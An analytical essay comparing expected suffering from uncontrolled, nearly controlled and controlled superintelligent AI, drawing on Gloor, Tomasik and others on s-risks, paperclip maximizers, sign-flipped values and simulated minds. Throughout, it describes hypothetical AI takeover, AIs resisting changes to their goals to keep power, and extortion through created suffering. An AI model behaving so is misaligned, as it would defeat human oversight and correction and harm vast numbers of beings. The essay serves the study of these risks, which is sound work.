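# Uncontrolled or nearly controlled AI: which is worse in expectation, and what the answer implies for AI safety priorities

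## The question and the three kinds of outcome it compares

AI safety is research on how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Many people in the field worry that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might gain lasting power over the world and use it for ends nobody chose. Its goals might be unrelated to anything humans value, or they might match human values almost exactly but with some error left in. Several writers, most of whom give priority to reducing suffering, have argued that the almost-right AI could be far worse, even though it sounds like the milder failure.

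The more common way of ranking outcomes doesn't allow this comparison. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, sorts superintelligent systems by whether humans control them and whether they are aligned, which roughly means whether they share human values. It ranks losing control of a misaligned system as the worst outcome, and a controlled but misaligned system as the next worst. An uncontrolled AI with alien goals and one with almost-human goals both fall into the worst category, because the ranking doesn't account for how wrong the goals are, which is the point in dispute.

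### Controlled, nearly controlled and uncontrolled AI

The vocabulary comes from *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a report for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gloor sorted bad AI outcomes by what the builders had managed to do.

A *controlled AI* has the goals its builders meant to give it, whether or not those goals are good. In one of Gloor's examples, the builders instruct the AI to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. The AI follows the instruction, and some of the new owners turn out to enjoy hurting others.

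A *nearly controlled AI* comes from builders who knew the risks, tried to give it good goals and narrowly failed. Suppose they want it to maximise the number of happy beings in the universe. They have to specify what counts as such a being and which conditions are good for it, but a programming mistake or an overlooked loophole makes the specification wrong. The AI then fills region after region of the universe with creatures living in conditions that are bad for them. Gloor calls this kind of failure a near miss. Brian Tomasik points out in a later essay on his website Reducing Suffering that the term can mislead, because in ordinary accident reports a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt, whereas here the harm happens because the attempt almost succeeded.

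An *uncontrolled AI* gains power with goals its builders never intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Gloor worries that this future could be worse than neutral, even though paperclips cannot suffer, because the robot workers, research programs and detailed simulations that the AI might build to make them could include minds that suffer.

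"Control" in this scheme refers to whether the AI has the intended goals and has little to do with whether humans can shut it down. Humans may be just as unable to stop a nearly controlled AI as an uncontrolled one. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) uses the word differently, dividing the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. The last kind would count as controlled in Gloor's sense if its builders installed the flawed values on purpose.

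The line between near misses and uncontrolled AI also needs care, because a conscientious team can end up with either. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, separate mistakes that leave the AI with a goal completely unlike what people value from mistakes that get human values mostly right but leave in a flaw that drastically changes the result. They call the second kind "flawed realization", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Only flawed realization is a near miss, so a well-meaning team that ends up with a paperclip maximizer has built an uncontrolled AI. Gloor gives no measure of how close is close enough, so estimates for either class depend somewhat on where one puts the borderline cases.

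Gloor's scheme needs one adjustment. He was cataloguing ways for things to go badly, and his heading for the controlled type is "Controlled AI gone bad". Comparing only bad outcomes would leave out the successes that control work aims for, so controlled AI must cover every case in which the AI has the goals its builders intended, whether the outcome is good or bad.

### What "worse in expectation" means

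Each of these classes holds many possible futures, so a comparison between classes is a comparison between averages. The expected suffering of a class is the suffering in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given that the class has occurred, and summed:

expected suffering = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Averages of this sort can differ from typical cases. In an invented example, 999 out of every 1,000 near misses would contain 10 units of suffering, the remaining one would contain a million, and every uncontrolled AI would produce 500. Almost every near miss would then be much milder than an uncontrolled AI, but the average near miss would contain about 1,010 units, roughly twice as much. Much of the disagreement about near misses concerns rare, extreme cases like the one in a thousand here.

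The calculation also leaves out how likely each class is. Near misses could be the worst kind of outcome and still contribute little to total expected suffering if hardly any AI project gets that close to success.

The suffering at stake is very large because a superintelligence could spread beyond Earth. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. They define a suffering risk, or *s-risk*, as the risk of an outcome with intense suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than in all of Earth's history. Bostrom's older term "existential risk" refers to threats that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. The two categories overlap, but an s-risk need not be an existential risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical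 Suffering* (2016), which credits Tomasik with essentially coining the newer term, gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future already holding 10³⁵ happy ones. This event is an s-risk, but it barely reduces humanity's potential.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish outcomes by how suffering compares with happiness. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, there is more suffering than in all of Earth's history, though the victims may be a small fraction of the population. In a *net suffering outcome*, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they do so among everyone who will ever live.

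An outcome counts as an s-risk if its suffering exceeds some threshold, so the term does not rank one s-risk against another. If the threshold is the suffering in Earth's history, outcomes from all three classes could exceed it, because an AI that colonises galaxies would act on a much larger scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk sets a more demanding threshold, relative to the suffering already expected in the future, but this does not rank the classes either. Ranking them requires at least rough estimates of how much suffering each would involve.

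### Who asked the question, and why

A *suffering-focused view* is a moral view that gives priority to preventing suffering over creating good things. People hold such views for different reasons. Sotala and Gloor mention the intuition that making existing people happy matters more than adding happy people to the world, and the conviction that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. In some Epicurean and Buddhist thought, happiness is the absence of suffering. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can reach similar conclusions. Someone can hold a suffering-focused view and still value happiness. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay last updated in 2021, Gloor uses the broader label "downside-focused" for views that in practice recommend making bad things less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies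 if it gives reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as creating optimised happiness.

Gloor imagines that 10 percent of possible futures continue as the world is now, with suffering confined to Earth, and that another 10 percent go badly wrong, with astronomical numbers of suffering minds spread through space. Turning every one of the Earthbound futures into a paradise would then prevent less suffering than lowering the probability of the bad ones by one percentage point. For someone who cares mainly about suffering, the best use of effort is therefore to steer away from the worst futures, so it is important to know which those are.

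A classical utilitarian weighs happiness and suffering equally, so that 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable ones are bad. On this view, the great loss from an uncontrolled AI is the flourishing civilisation that will now never exist. Near misses are also worrying, because a universe of wretched minds would be a catastrophe, but the huge upside of success makes work on control look attractive. A suffering-focused person gives the lost civilisation much less weight and mainly compares the suffering in each outcome. By that measure, an AI with almost-human values is not obviously better than one that makes paperclips.

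The question, in roughly this form, goes back to Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, parts of which date from May 2014. He had found no detailed analysis of how people who prioritize preventing suffering over other values should approach advanced AI, and he thought this was a serious gap. In one section he asks whether a "human-inspired AI" or a "rogue AI" would cause more suffering. He argued that a rogue AI would create a great deal of digital life, so he rejected the popular assumption that it would end suffering by killing everything.

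Tomasik's comparison had two sides, and he gave each a list of made-up scores. The scores add up to slightly more suffering for the human-inspired AI. He raised near misses only afterwards and did not include them in the scores. He suggested that the risk of a near miss may be highest in a "middle ground", where safety work has brought an AI's goals close to human values but isn't good enough to keep humans in charge. He attached "huge error bars" to the whole analysis.

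Gloor, who credits the central idea of his 2016 report to Tomasik, made near misses a separate category. He also argued that the comparison affects which AI *architectures* (basic ways of building AI, such as reinforcement learning or imitation of the brain) safety researchers should work on. If uncontrolled AI is worse in expectation than "(nearly-)controlled" AI, he wrote, people trying to reduce suffering can worry less about whether an architecture is easy to control and concentrate on the one most likely to produce superintelligence.

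### An ambiguity in the comparison

The brackets in "(nearly-)controlled" make Gloor's comparison ambiguous. He might be comparing uncontrolled AI with near misses alone, or with all possible outcomes of a serious attempt at control, both near misses and successes.

Write U, N and C for the expected suffering from uncontrolled, nearly controlled and controlled AI. Let q be the probability that an attempt which gets at least close succeeds completely. If the comparison is with near misses alone, Gloor's condition is

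U > N

and if it is with near misses and successes together, the condition is

U > qC + (1 − q)N.

Suppose that U is 100, N is 150 and C is 40. Uncontrolled AI is then less bad than a near miss, so the narrow condition fails. But if half of all close attempts succeed, their average is 95, so uncontrolled AI is worse and the broad condition holds. It would fail if q were below about 45 percent. The two conditions can disagree whenever U lies between C and N, which is a real possibility whether C or N is the higher of the two. Tomasik's scores are a reason not to assume that full control brings the least suffering.

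Gloor's text has some support for both versions. When he discusses which safety problems to solve first, he says that near misses "may be worse than outcomes with uncontrolled AI", and there he clearly means near misses by themselves. If they are worse, his condition about architectures can hold only on the broad version, and only with enough harmless successes to lower the average harm. He may well have intended this, but he does not say so.

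It makes sense to estimate U, N and C separately and to state q on its own, because a single figure for "attempts at control" would hide what people disagree about.

### Why the answer matters

If a near miss leads to less suffering than an uncontrolled AI, every step from alien goals towards human ones helps, even when the project falls short. If it leads to more, a step that gets only as far as "almost right" does harm. In the invented numbers above, moving an AI project from no control to a close attempt raises expected suffering from 100 to 139 if the attempt has a 10 percent chance of full success, but lowers it to 62 if the chance is 80 percent.

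Tomasik gives an everyday example of how an honest attempt can do worse than none. In 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning written by hackers. Charles Delavan, an aide asked to check it, meant to type that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". He also told Podesta to change his password, and the hackers got in. The reply was harmful because it was almost entirely correct, whereas gibberish would have done no damage.

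Similar worries exist outside the literature on suffering. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines a related dilemma, in which aligning an AI with human goals lowers the risk that it seizes power but may raise the risk that people misuse it.

Tomasik thought the answer bears on whether suffering-focused people should work on AI risk at all or give other projects priority. Gloor came to think that this general question might matter less than it first appeared, because "AI safety" covers many kinds of work and people can choose the kinds that make the worst outcomes less likely. That is reasonable, but the comparison is still needed, because choosing that work requires knowing where the worst outcomes lie.

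The task is to estimate how much suffering uncontrolled, nearly controlled and controlled AI would each lead to, and to check the guesses about near misses against the ways trained models have actually failed. We then need to combine the estimates and see how much of the result still holds when the inputs change. We can judge which kinds of safety work to favour, and on which architectures, only after these steps.

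## Estimating the suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause

Most of the suffering that Gloor feared from an uncontrolled AI would come from *instrumental computation*, the computing an AI does as a means to its goals, such as research, planning and running its workers. An estimate of U, the expected suffering from uncontrolled AI, can start from four factors:

suffering = R × c × s × i

R is the amount of resources the AI acquires, c is the share it spends on instrumental computation, s is the share of that computation which is sentient and suffers, and i is the intensity of suffering per unit of computation. "Computation" has to include robot bodies and laboratory animals as well as programs, since an AI could use all of them as tools.

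Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in one causes a tenfold error in the result. They also aren't independent, so it is safer to calculate the product for each kind of AI and then average the products than to average each factor separately. Suppose two kinds of AI are equally likely. One acquires 100 units of resources and uses 1 percent of them for instrumental computation, and the other acquires one unit and uses 99 percent. Each uses about one unit for instrumental computation, but averaging the factors separately gives 50.5 units times 50 percent, or about 25 units.

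### How much the AI would acquire

Most large goals are easier to reach with more matter and energy, so Gloor expects almost any powerful AI to colonise space. Tomasik thinks many uncontrolled AIs would take over gradually, as machines first become useful trading partners, then put humans out of business and finally gather most of the political power.

The total suffering also depends on how long the AI stays in control. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives a reason to expect its control to last: an AI judges any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, so it will generally try to prevent the change. Tomasik adds that a computer, unlike a human king, can reprogram its servants to obey, so the main threat to its rule is outside attack.

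This assumes an agent with one definite, large goal. Tomasik calls the paperclip maximizer "almost certainly too simplistic", because a real uncontrolled AI might not be a unified agent, and a loose collection of systems with muddled aims might expand less. Still, R probably matters less than the other factors when comparing the classes, because uncontrolled, nearly controlled and controlled AIs would have much the same reasons to expand. The exception is an AI whose goal needs so little that it might not expand.

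### Workers and researchers

Tomasik imagines that after the takeover, the AI would need robots of many shapes, virtual scientists to study physics and computer hardware, engineers to plan the colonisation of the solar system, and a way to control them all.

In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions packaged as a unit to do one task. Tomasik's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* extends the word to any part of a larger system that does a job of its own. *Suffering subroutines* are parts that might themselves suffer to some degree, and the term usually refers to parts too simple to speak up for themselves. Gloor applies it to the AI's workers and researchers, which might function very differently from human ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide compares their position to slavery. Apart from punishments, slaveholders mostly caused suffering because they wanted work done and gave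 no weight to the suffering of the people who did it, not because they aimed to cause it.

The number of such workers an AI would need is uncertain. Tomasik points out that setting up a paperclip factory on a new planet takes adaptable intelligence, because conditions differ between planets. Once the factory runs, simple machines supervised by a few robots could repeat fixed steps with few accidents, no hunger and no conflict. Nanotechnology might make even factories unnecessary. Tomasik guesses that the AI would also use at least a few planets' worth of computing power for science, strategy and preparing for an alien invasion. This would be a tiny share of a galaxy with billions of planets, but it could still run an enormous number of minds.

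Geometry supports his picture. If the AI spreads outward roughly as a sphere, the frontier grows with the square of the radius and the settled interior with the cube, so the share of workers that face anything unfamiliar would keep falling even as their number rose. But the picture fits the goal of making paperclips better than it fits some other goals. Paperclips need no computation once made, whereas an AI that valued something computationally demanding would have to keep computing for as long as it existed.

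### Simulations and experiments

An AI can learn about minds by making copies of them. Nick Bostrom used the term *mind crime* for harm done to minds inside a computer. Sotala and Gloor repeat his example of an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, studies their psychology in various situations, and then destroys them. An AI might also rerun the evolution of life many times to find out how common alien civilisations are and what they tend to value, and these runs would contain huge numbers of animals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, another essay by Tomasik, warns that simulations could include many copies of wild animals, most of which die painfully after short lives. In his made-up scores, experiments and simulations count for more than the AI's workers.

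The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that simulating animals in fine detail makes forecasts more accurate, and that the same detail might make the simulated creatures sentient. Tomasik appeals to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's concept of computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some systems is to run through every step. Ecosystems and brains may be such systems.

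Tomasik also gives the best reason to doubt that an AI would run vast numbers of detailed simulations. Simulating how one protein folds takes a supercomputer with vastly more atoms than the protein, and the simulation runs far slower than the real process. If simulations cannot become much more efficient, a faithful simulation of a planet would need a computer at least as big as the planet. An AI that owned billions of planets could then study at most billions of worlds, so it would have to use simpler models. Ecologists already get useful results from very coarse models, which contain no animal minds. To study how life begins, the AI might reproduce the chemistry of other planets in a laboratory instead of simulating it.

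But a simpler simulation may still contain minds. Tomasik suggests treating most of a planet abstractly and saving the detail for the structures that matter most, such as the cells of organisms, which would leave out the rocks and weather but keep the brains. Whether the AI needs to simulate brains depends largely on what it is trying to learn. It probably wouldn't need any to estimate how often life arises, but it might need many to predict how an alien civilisation would bargain. Then again, people predict their friends quite well without simulating neurons, and a superintelligence should be better at this.

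### War between expanding AIs

If life is common enough in the universe, AIs that expand from different planets will eventually meet. Gloor thinks they might reach a compromise or fight over resources where their territories touch.

An uncontrolled AI may have no rivals to fight. In the comments on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016), a reader named Eliezer argued that an AI six hours ahead of its nearest competitor would win outright and then have every reason to prevent competitors from arising anywhere within its reach. Schwitzgebel answered that suppressing every possible rival across great distances is much harder than dominating Earth. He also raised the possibility that distant parts of one AI, unable to coordinate, might split into competing superintelligences. The original AI could then end up at war with these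 offshoots.

Threats are a greater worry than the suffering of robot soldiers. Tomasik suggests that an AI could switch off fear and pain in its robots to make them fight better, although a robot might still be distressed at failing in its task. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent that cares about suffering. This would leave both sides worse off than a deal, so rational AIs would have an incentive to avoid it. But human rivals have the same incentive and still go to war, for instance because each side hides its strength or cannot trust the other's promises. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects the known causes of human conflict to apply to AIs as well.

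A threat to torture simulated people would not influence a paperclip maximizer. Such extortion works only against a compassionate AI, so it would not occur in a universe with only indifferent AIs.

### Would any of it suffer?

The sentience factor s is the hardest of the four to estimate. It depends on whether instrumental computation involves experience and, if so, whether that experience is bad.

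In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2016), the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that a superintelligence might not be conscious. She associated human consciousness with new tasks that demand slow, focused attention, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely mostly on unconscious processing. A superintelligence might already have mastered every task, so a self-improving system might eliminate consciousness to become more efficient. Schneider also thought that silicon might be unable to support experience, or might do so only if someone deliberately engineered it.

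Tomasik finds the efficiency argument plausible for finished factories but objects to one part of it, because an AI searching a vast database may be doing something quite like what a conscious brain does when it draws on many of its regions to answer a question. Schwitzgebel replied to Schneider that an AI need never run out of new problems, since mathematical problems can be arbitrarily hard and an AI competing with other AIs always gains by thinking a little better than they do. He added that many scientific theories tie consciousness to information being available throughout a system, and that a large AI would need to share information in this way to coordinate its parts.

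Another reader, who builds such systems, objected that the code for sharing information looks no different from the code for memory or for recognising objects, and that it was hard to see why that code in particular should produce experience. Schwitzgebel agreed that sharing information isn't sufficient for experience. He took it as evidence only in systems already sophisticated enough to be candidates.

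This debate is mostly about the AI's central mind, but U depends mainly on the subordinates because they would be far more numerous. An AI can give a worker a finished skill, so most workers might never need to learn anything or know what the rest of the system is doing. Schwitzgebel's reasons therefore apply more strongly to virtual scientists and frontier explorers than to factory machines.

More recent opinion is no more settled. Two pages on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, address the question. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* gives a best guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, with more uncertainty every year. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* extends that guess to most AIs smarter than humans, on the grounds that conscious feeling is probably not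 the only way to guide thought. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic writers on AI control, so they have no obvious motive to make an uncontrolled AI sound harmless.

Even if instrumental computation is probably not conscious, the expected value of s can still be well above zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that no instrumental computation is sentient and a 10 percent chance that half of it suffers. The expected value of s is then 5 percent, and 5 percent of the instrumental computation in a galaxy is a large amount.

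Tomasik's views are far more permissive. He treats sentience as a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary between people and simpler programs. In a 2014 paper, he suggested that some existing robots and reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards, may be marginally sentient. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), which he also wrote, gives automated stock trading as an example of a system that people might regard as at least somewhat conscious. On this view, avoiding low-level suffering would mean avoiding computation altogether. He therefore considers whether the total amount of computation might be a better guide to future suffering than how humanely a civilisation treats its more advanced minds. He says he is undecided about how much such simple processes matter.

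Their suffering is also hard to count. In one of Tomasik's examples, twenty programs write to the same region of a disk, one after another. If each program's goal is to keep its own pattern there, nineteen of the twenty goals are frustrated. If each program's goal is only that the disk hold some pattern, all twenty goals are met. The programs behave the same way in both cases, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which description is right.

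Simulated animals need a separate estimate. Schneider's point about efficiency doesn't apply to them, because an AI making an accurate copy of an animal has a reason to keep whatever drives the animal's behaviour. Her doubt that silicon can support consciousness still applies, and if she is right, even a perfect simulation of a wounded gazelle feels nothing. Otherwise, simulated animals could suffer even if none of the AI's workers were conscious.

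### Whether workers would need pain

Experience need not be unpleasant, but Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that its evolution suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses such as escape or attack, whereas positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that supplies its workers with everything they need might see no point in their building up resources of their own, and could then give them negative emotions but no positive ones.

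But evolution is weak evidence of what an engineer would choose. It could only modify existing creatures, each of which had to look after itself, whereas an AI can design minds from scratch. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", or differences between greater and lesser pleasure. Gloor says it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they occasionally suffered. Severe pain also tends to disable the creature that feels it, which would make a worker less useful.

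Gloor warns that an AI without an explicit preference against suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. Such an AI would also remove suffering if that saved even slightly on resources. So this part of s may be close to all or nothing. Either all or none of the AI's workers might be painless, depending on whether painless workers need slightly fewer resources than suffering ones or slightly more, which nobody knows yet.

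### How intense the suffering would be

The intensity of workers' suffering has a practical limit, since a warning signal only has to be strong enough to change behaviour. Simulated animals would suffer about as much as real ones do, including from predation and starvation. Tomasik expects no digital equivalent of anaesthesia in such research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, an AI might not ease the animals' pain because doing so would make the simulation less faithful and take effort.

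Much worse suffering is conceivable. Sotala and Gloor cite Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, who discussed civilisations that arrange matter to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. An uncontrolled AI with an unrelated goal would have no reason to maximise suffering, except perhaps to make a threat. Apart from extortion, the case for a high U therefore depends on the quantity of instrumental computation, with suffering in the range of intensity that animals already experience.

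### Why a modest goal might be worse

How much instrumental computation an AI does depends on what else it could do with the resources. An agent's *opportunity cost* is how much of its own goal it gives up when it uses resources for something else. Gloor credits Shulman with the idea of distinguishing two kinds of uncontrolled AI by opportunity cost.

A paperclip maximizer has a *resource-hungry goal*, one that more resources always help it achieve. Each computer it builds uses matter that could have become paperclips, so it builds one only if doing so leads to more paperclips overall. Gloor's "paperclip protector", which aims only to keep a single paperclip safe, has a *satiable goal*, one that takes few resources to fulfil. So does an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Once the paperclip is in a vault, the protector has no better use for the rest of the galaxy than studying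 what might threaten the paperclip. Gloor concluded that protectors are the kind of uncontrolled AI to avoid.

An illustrative model shows how large the difference could be. An AI owns 100 units of resources and uses x of them for security, which here means all the research, simulation, planning and defence that keep its project from failing. The project succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), which is zero when x is 0, 50 percent when x is 1 and 90 percent when x is 9, but never reaches 100 percent.

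The maximizer turns whatever is left into paperclips, so it chooses x to maximise

(100 − x) · x/(x + 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 100 = 0, so x = √101 − 1, or about 9. At that point, moving one more unit from paperclips to security would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point. With 91 units left for paperclips, this adds 0.9 units of paperclips in expectation, which equals the expected loss from making one unit fewer.

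The protector needs one unit for its paperclip and cares only about the probability of success, so it puts the other 99 units into security, eleven times as much as the maximizer does.

The gap widens as total resources grow. With R units in total, the maximizer puts √(R + 1) − 1 into security. With a million units, that is 999, or about 0.1 percent, while the protector puts in all but one. The square root comes from the formula for success, and a different formula would give a different rate, but the general pattern is more robust. Whenever security has diminishing returns, a resource-hungry AI stops adding it at some point, while a satiable one has no reason to stop.

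### How well the argument holds up

The protector has little reason to continue, either. Its last unit of security raises the chance of success only from 98.99 to 99.00 percent, so even a small drawback to further spending could outweigh the gain. If each unit in use lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, perhaps because a larger operation attracts enemies, the protector maximises x/(x + 1) − x/100 and stops at 9 units. The maximizer, facing the same risk, stops at about 6, so most of the difference between them disappears.

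There might also be a limit to how much computation is useful. If nothing beyond 20 units improves security, the protector uses about twice as much as the maximizer instead of eleven times as much, and if the limit is 5 units they use the same amount. The superintelligence Schneider describes, which has mastered everything, would have reached such a limit. But some research always remains at least slightly useful. To estimate a proportion near 10 percent with a standard error of one percentage point, an AI needs about 900 random trials, and for a standard error of a tenth of a point it needs about 90,000. If each trial is a simulated planet, a maximizer would soon go back to making paperclips, but a protector might keep running trials to get a more precise estimate.

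Security could consist entirely of things that don't suffer, such as armour and spare fuel. The model also leaves out the labour of making paperclips. If a tenth of the maximizer's other 91 units went to workers as prone to suffering as its security programs, its total would double. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest if Tomasik is right that paperclip factories need very little sentience.

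A satiable AI might not expand. Gloor thinks it would, and he cites Bostrom's point that even an AI that had only its own reward signal to protect would want other galaxies for protection, research and to keep its options open. This reasoning is sound for an AI that pursues as much safety as possible, but an AI that considered 99 percent safe enough might never leave Earth. In the basic model, protectors cause less expected suffering than maximizers if fewer than about one in eleven protectors expand.

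Gloor adds that protectors may be easier to bargain with. A maximizer could offer to guard the protector's paperclip in exchange for most of its territory, and the protector would lose almost nothing by agreeing. The maximizer would then use that territory to make paperclips, whereas the protector would have used it to study remote dangers. Someone who wanted to reduce suffering could presumably get a protector to agree just as easily, if they had something to offer.

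Tomasik's list of extreme things an uncontrolled AI might do raises a different problem. One example is an AI that spends all its resources on physics, looking for a way to get astronomically more of what it values. Suppose a research programme uses half of the maximizer's 100 units and has a 1 percent chance of multiplying the other half a thousandfold. The expected result is about 550 units, compared with 100 if it skips the research. A protector would gain nothing from such a gamble. So if very large gains are possible, the maximizer might do nearly as much instrumental computation as the protector, at least until it succeeds or gives up.

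Shulman identifies a real difference in incentives, which gives some reason to expect a larger c from satiable goals. But the factor of eleven is unreliable, because modest changes to the model shrink it to almost nothing and the prospect of a big enough prize could reverse it.

### Goals that aim at less of something

Tomasik's list for uncontrolled AI also includes altering physics. An AI might find a way to make the universe, or a multiverse that contains it, larger, longer-lasting, or able to hold more computation, which would multiply whatever suffering it contained. An AI with a minimizing goal, such as having as little cancer as possible, would try to do the reverse, and Tomasik counts that as suffering prevented. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers, and that a sophisticated AI would probably have goals of both kinds.

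Only that one entry changes sign. A minimizer that hunts for cancer across galaxies still needs workers and research, and it can never be certain that it has found the last tumour. It also makes no product, so it doesn't have to divide its resources between production and computation. By Shulman's reasoning, it is among the worst uncontrolled AIs, along with the paperclip protector. Yet Tomasik thinks a minimizer would be "vastly preferable" to a maximizer. The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI could change how much universe there is. If no AI can, Tomasik's entry is zero for both kinds, and the extra computation makes the minimizer worse.

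## Estimating the suffering a nearly controlled AI would cause

A paperclip maximizer's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, so any minds that suffer under it are tools for that goal. A nearly controlled AI also needs workers and research, but because its builders tried to make it care about people, animals or happiness, creating minds may itself be its goal. If it gets their brains or living conditions slightly wrong, it will repeat the mistake on every planet it reaches.

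An estimate of N, the expected suffering from near misses, therefore needs a second term beside the one for instrumental computation:

suffering = R × (c × s × i + g × m × j)

R is again the AI's resources, and c × s × i is the suffering from instrumental computation per unit of resources. The AI spends a share g of its resources on minds that it creates for their own sake. A share m of these minds are miserable, and j is the intensity of their misery. For a paperclip maximizer, g is zero because it creates no minds for their own sake.

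The new term can be large even when almost everything goes right. The resource-hungry AI in the earlier model had 100 units of resources and used about 9 for instrumental computation and 91 for paperclips. If 5 percent of the instrumental computation suffers, it adds 0.45 units of suffering. If the AI made minds instead of paperclips, and 99 percent of them were happy, the miserable 1 percent would add another 0.91 units. Provided their misery is as intense as that of the suffering computation, total suffering would be about three times as high, even though a classical utilitarian would consider this future a great success.

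There is also less doubt about sentience when an AI's values are close to human ones. Nobody knows whether a factory robot would feel anything, but an AI that tries to make happy beings is at least trying to make beings that feel. Tomasik gives a similar reason in his near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, where he argues that some of these AIs would create many creatures built more like the ones humans sympathise with. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide makes the more general point that most possible goals don't involve suffering, so an AI that misses human values by a wide margin will probably be indifferent to it. If training almost succeeds, suffering becomes important to the AI's decisions, and a small error can then lead the AI to cause more of it.

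### Minds that are slightly wrong

In MisconfiguredMinds, one of Tomasik's two examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are slightly abnormal. The creatures might live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks this example is more realistic than his other one, in which the AI's goal is reversed, but still too simple.

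The AI's concept of happiness could also be wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such an AI could deliberately maximise the number of minds in a state that it classes as happiness but that is really suffering. In that case m would be close to 1. An AI that copies one design everywhere also copies its defects. Errors then don't average out as they might among billions of separate human decisions, so either nearly all of the creatures are fine or nearly all are wretched.

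Leighton and Veldran, in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, list the replication of lives containing severe, chronic suffering among the dangers of an AI with flawed values. An AI that accurately copied ordinary human lives would also reproduce the lives of people in constant pain. This would count as a near miss only if its builders had asked it to create good lives.

The amount of suffering also depends on which creatures the AI chooses to create. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik estimates that an AI could simulate roughly 28 cows with the resources needed for one human. He admits that this is crude, since the resources needed might depend on connections between neurons or on something else. But many people who care about animals would say a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human. If a cow's suffering counts for a fifth of a human's,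 for example, 28 miserable cows are as bad as 5.6 miserable humans. Persuading people to care about cows could then make a near miss worse, because the AI would learn to fill space with cows. The same goes for persuading people that digital minds matter, if such minds need far fewer resources than biological ones.

### Values with the sign reversed

In Tomasik's other example, SignFlip, people tell an AI to maximise V, a perfect mathematical description of human values that assigns a number to every possible future. A cosmic ray strikes the computer's memory and turns V into −V, so the AI seeks the future that humans would rate lowest. It spreads through the galaxies and fills them with torment.

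In SignFlip, suffering is the AI's goal, so the scenario is far worse per unit of resources than MisconfiguredMinds. In the formula, g and m are near 1 and j is as high as physics allows. The same error in a paperclip maximizer would be almost harmless, because an AI that minimizes paperclips can only prevent the few that people would have made.

Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, calls an outcome *hyperexistential* if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI that maximises human values is dangerously close in design to one that minimises them. This closeness matters more than how rare AIs that minimise human values are among all possible AIs. Suppose a full description of human values takes a million binary digits. Someone building a paperclip maximiser would have to get all million digits right by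 accident to produce an AI that minimises human values, while someone who has already written the description into an AI would need to get only one more digit wrong.

The more accurately an AI's goals describe what people value, the more suffering it would cause if those goals were reversed. Tomasik suggests that people with unusual moral concerns should perhaps keep them out of an AI whose goals might end up reversed. If enough people came to care about insects, the reversed AI would torture ants and cockroaches as well.

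Choosing a different moral theory doesn't avoid these risks either. Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, and classical utilitarianism have the same worst outcome, so reversing either one gives the same result. Tomasik notes, half in jest, that the safest theory under SignFlip would be one that values happiness and ignores suffering, since reversing it would give an AI no reason to create pain. But builders who held this theory would want to fill the universe with happy minds, which is how MisconfiguredMinds begins. Negative utilitarians would avoid that danger because they wouldn't try to create those minds.

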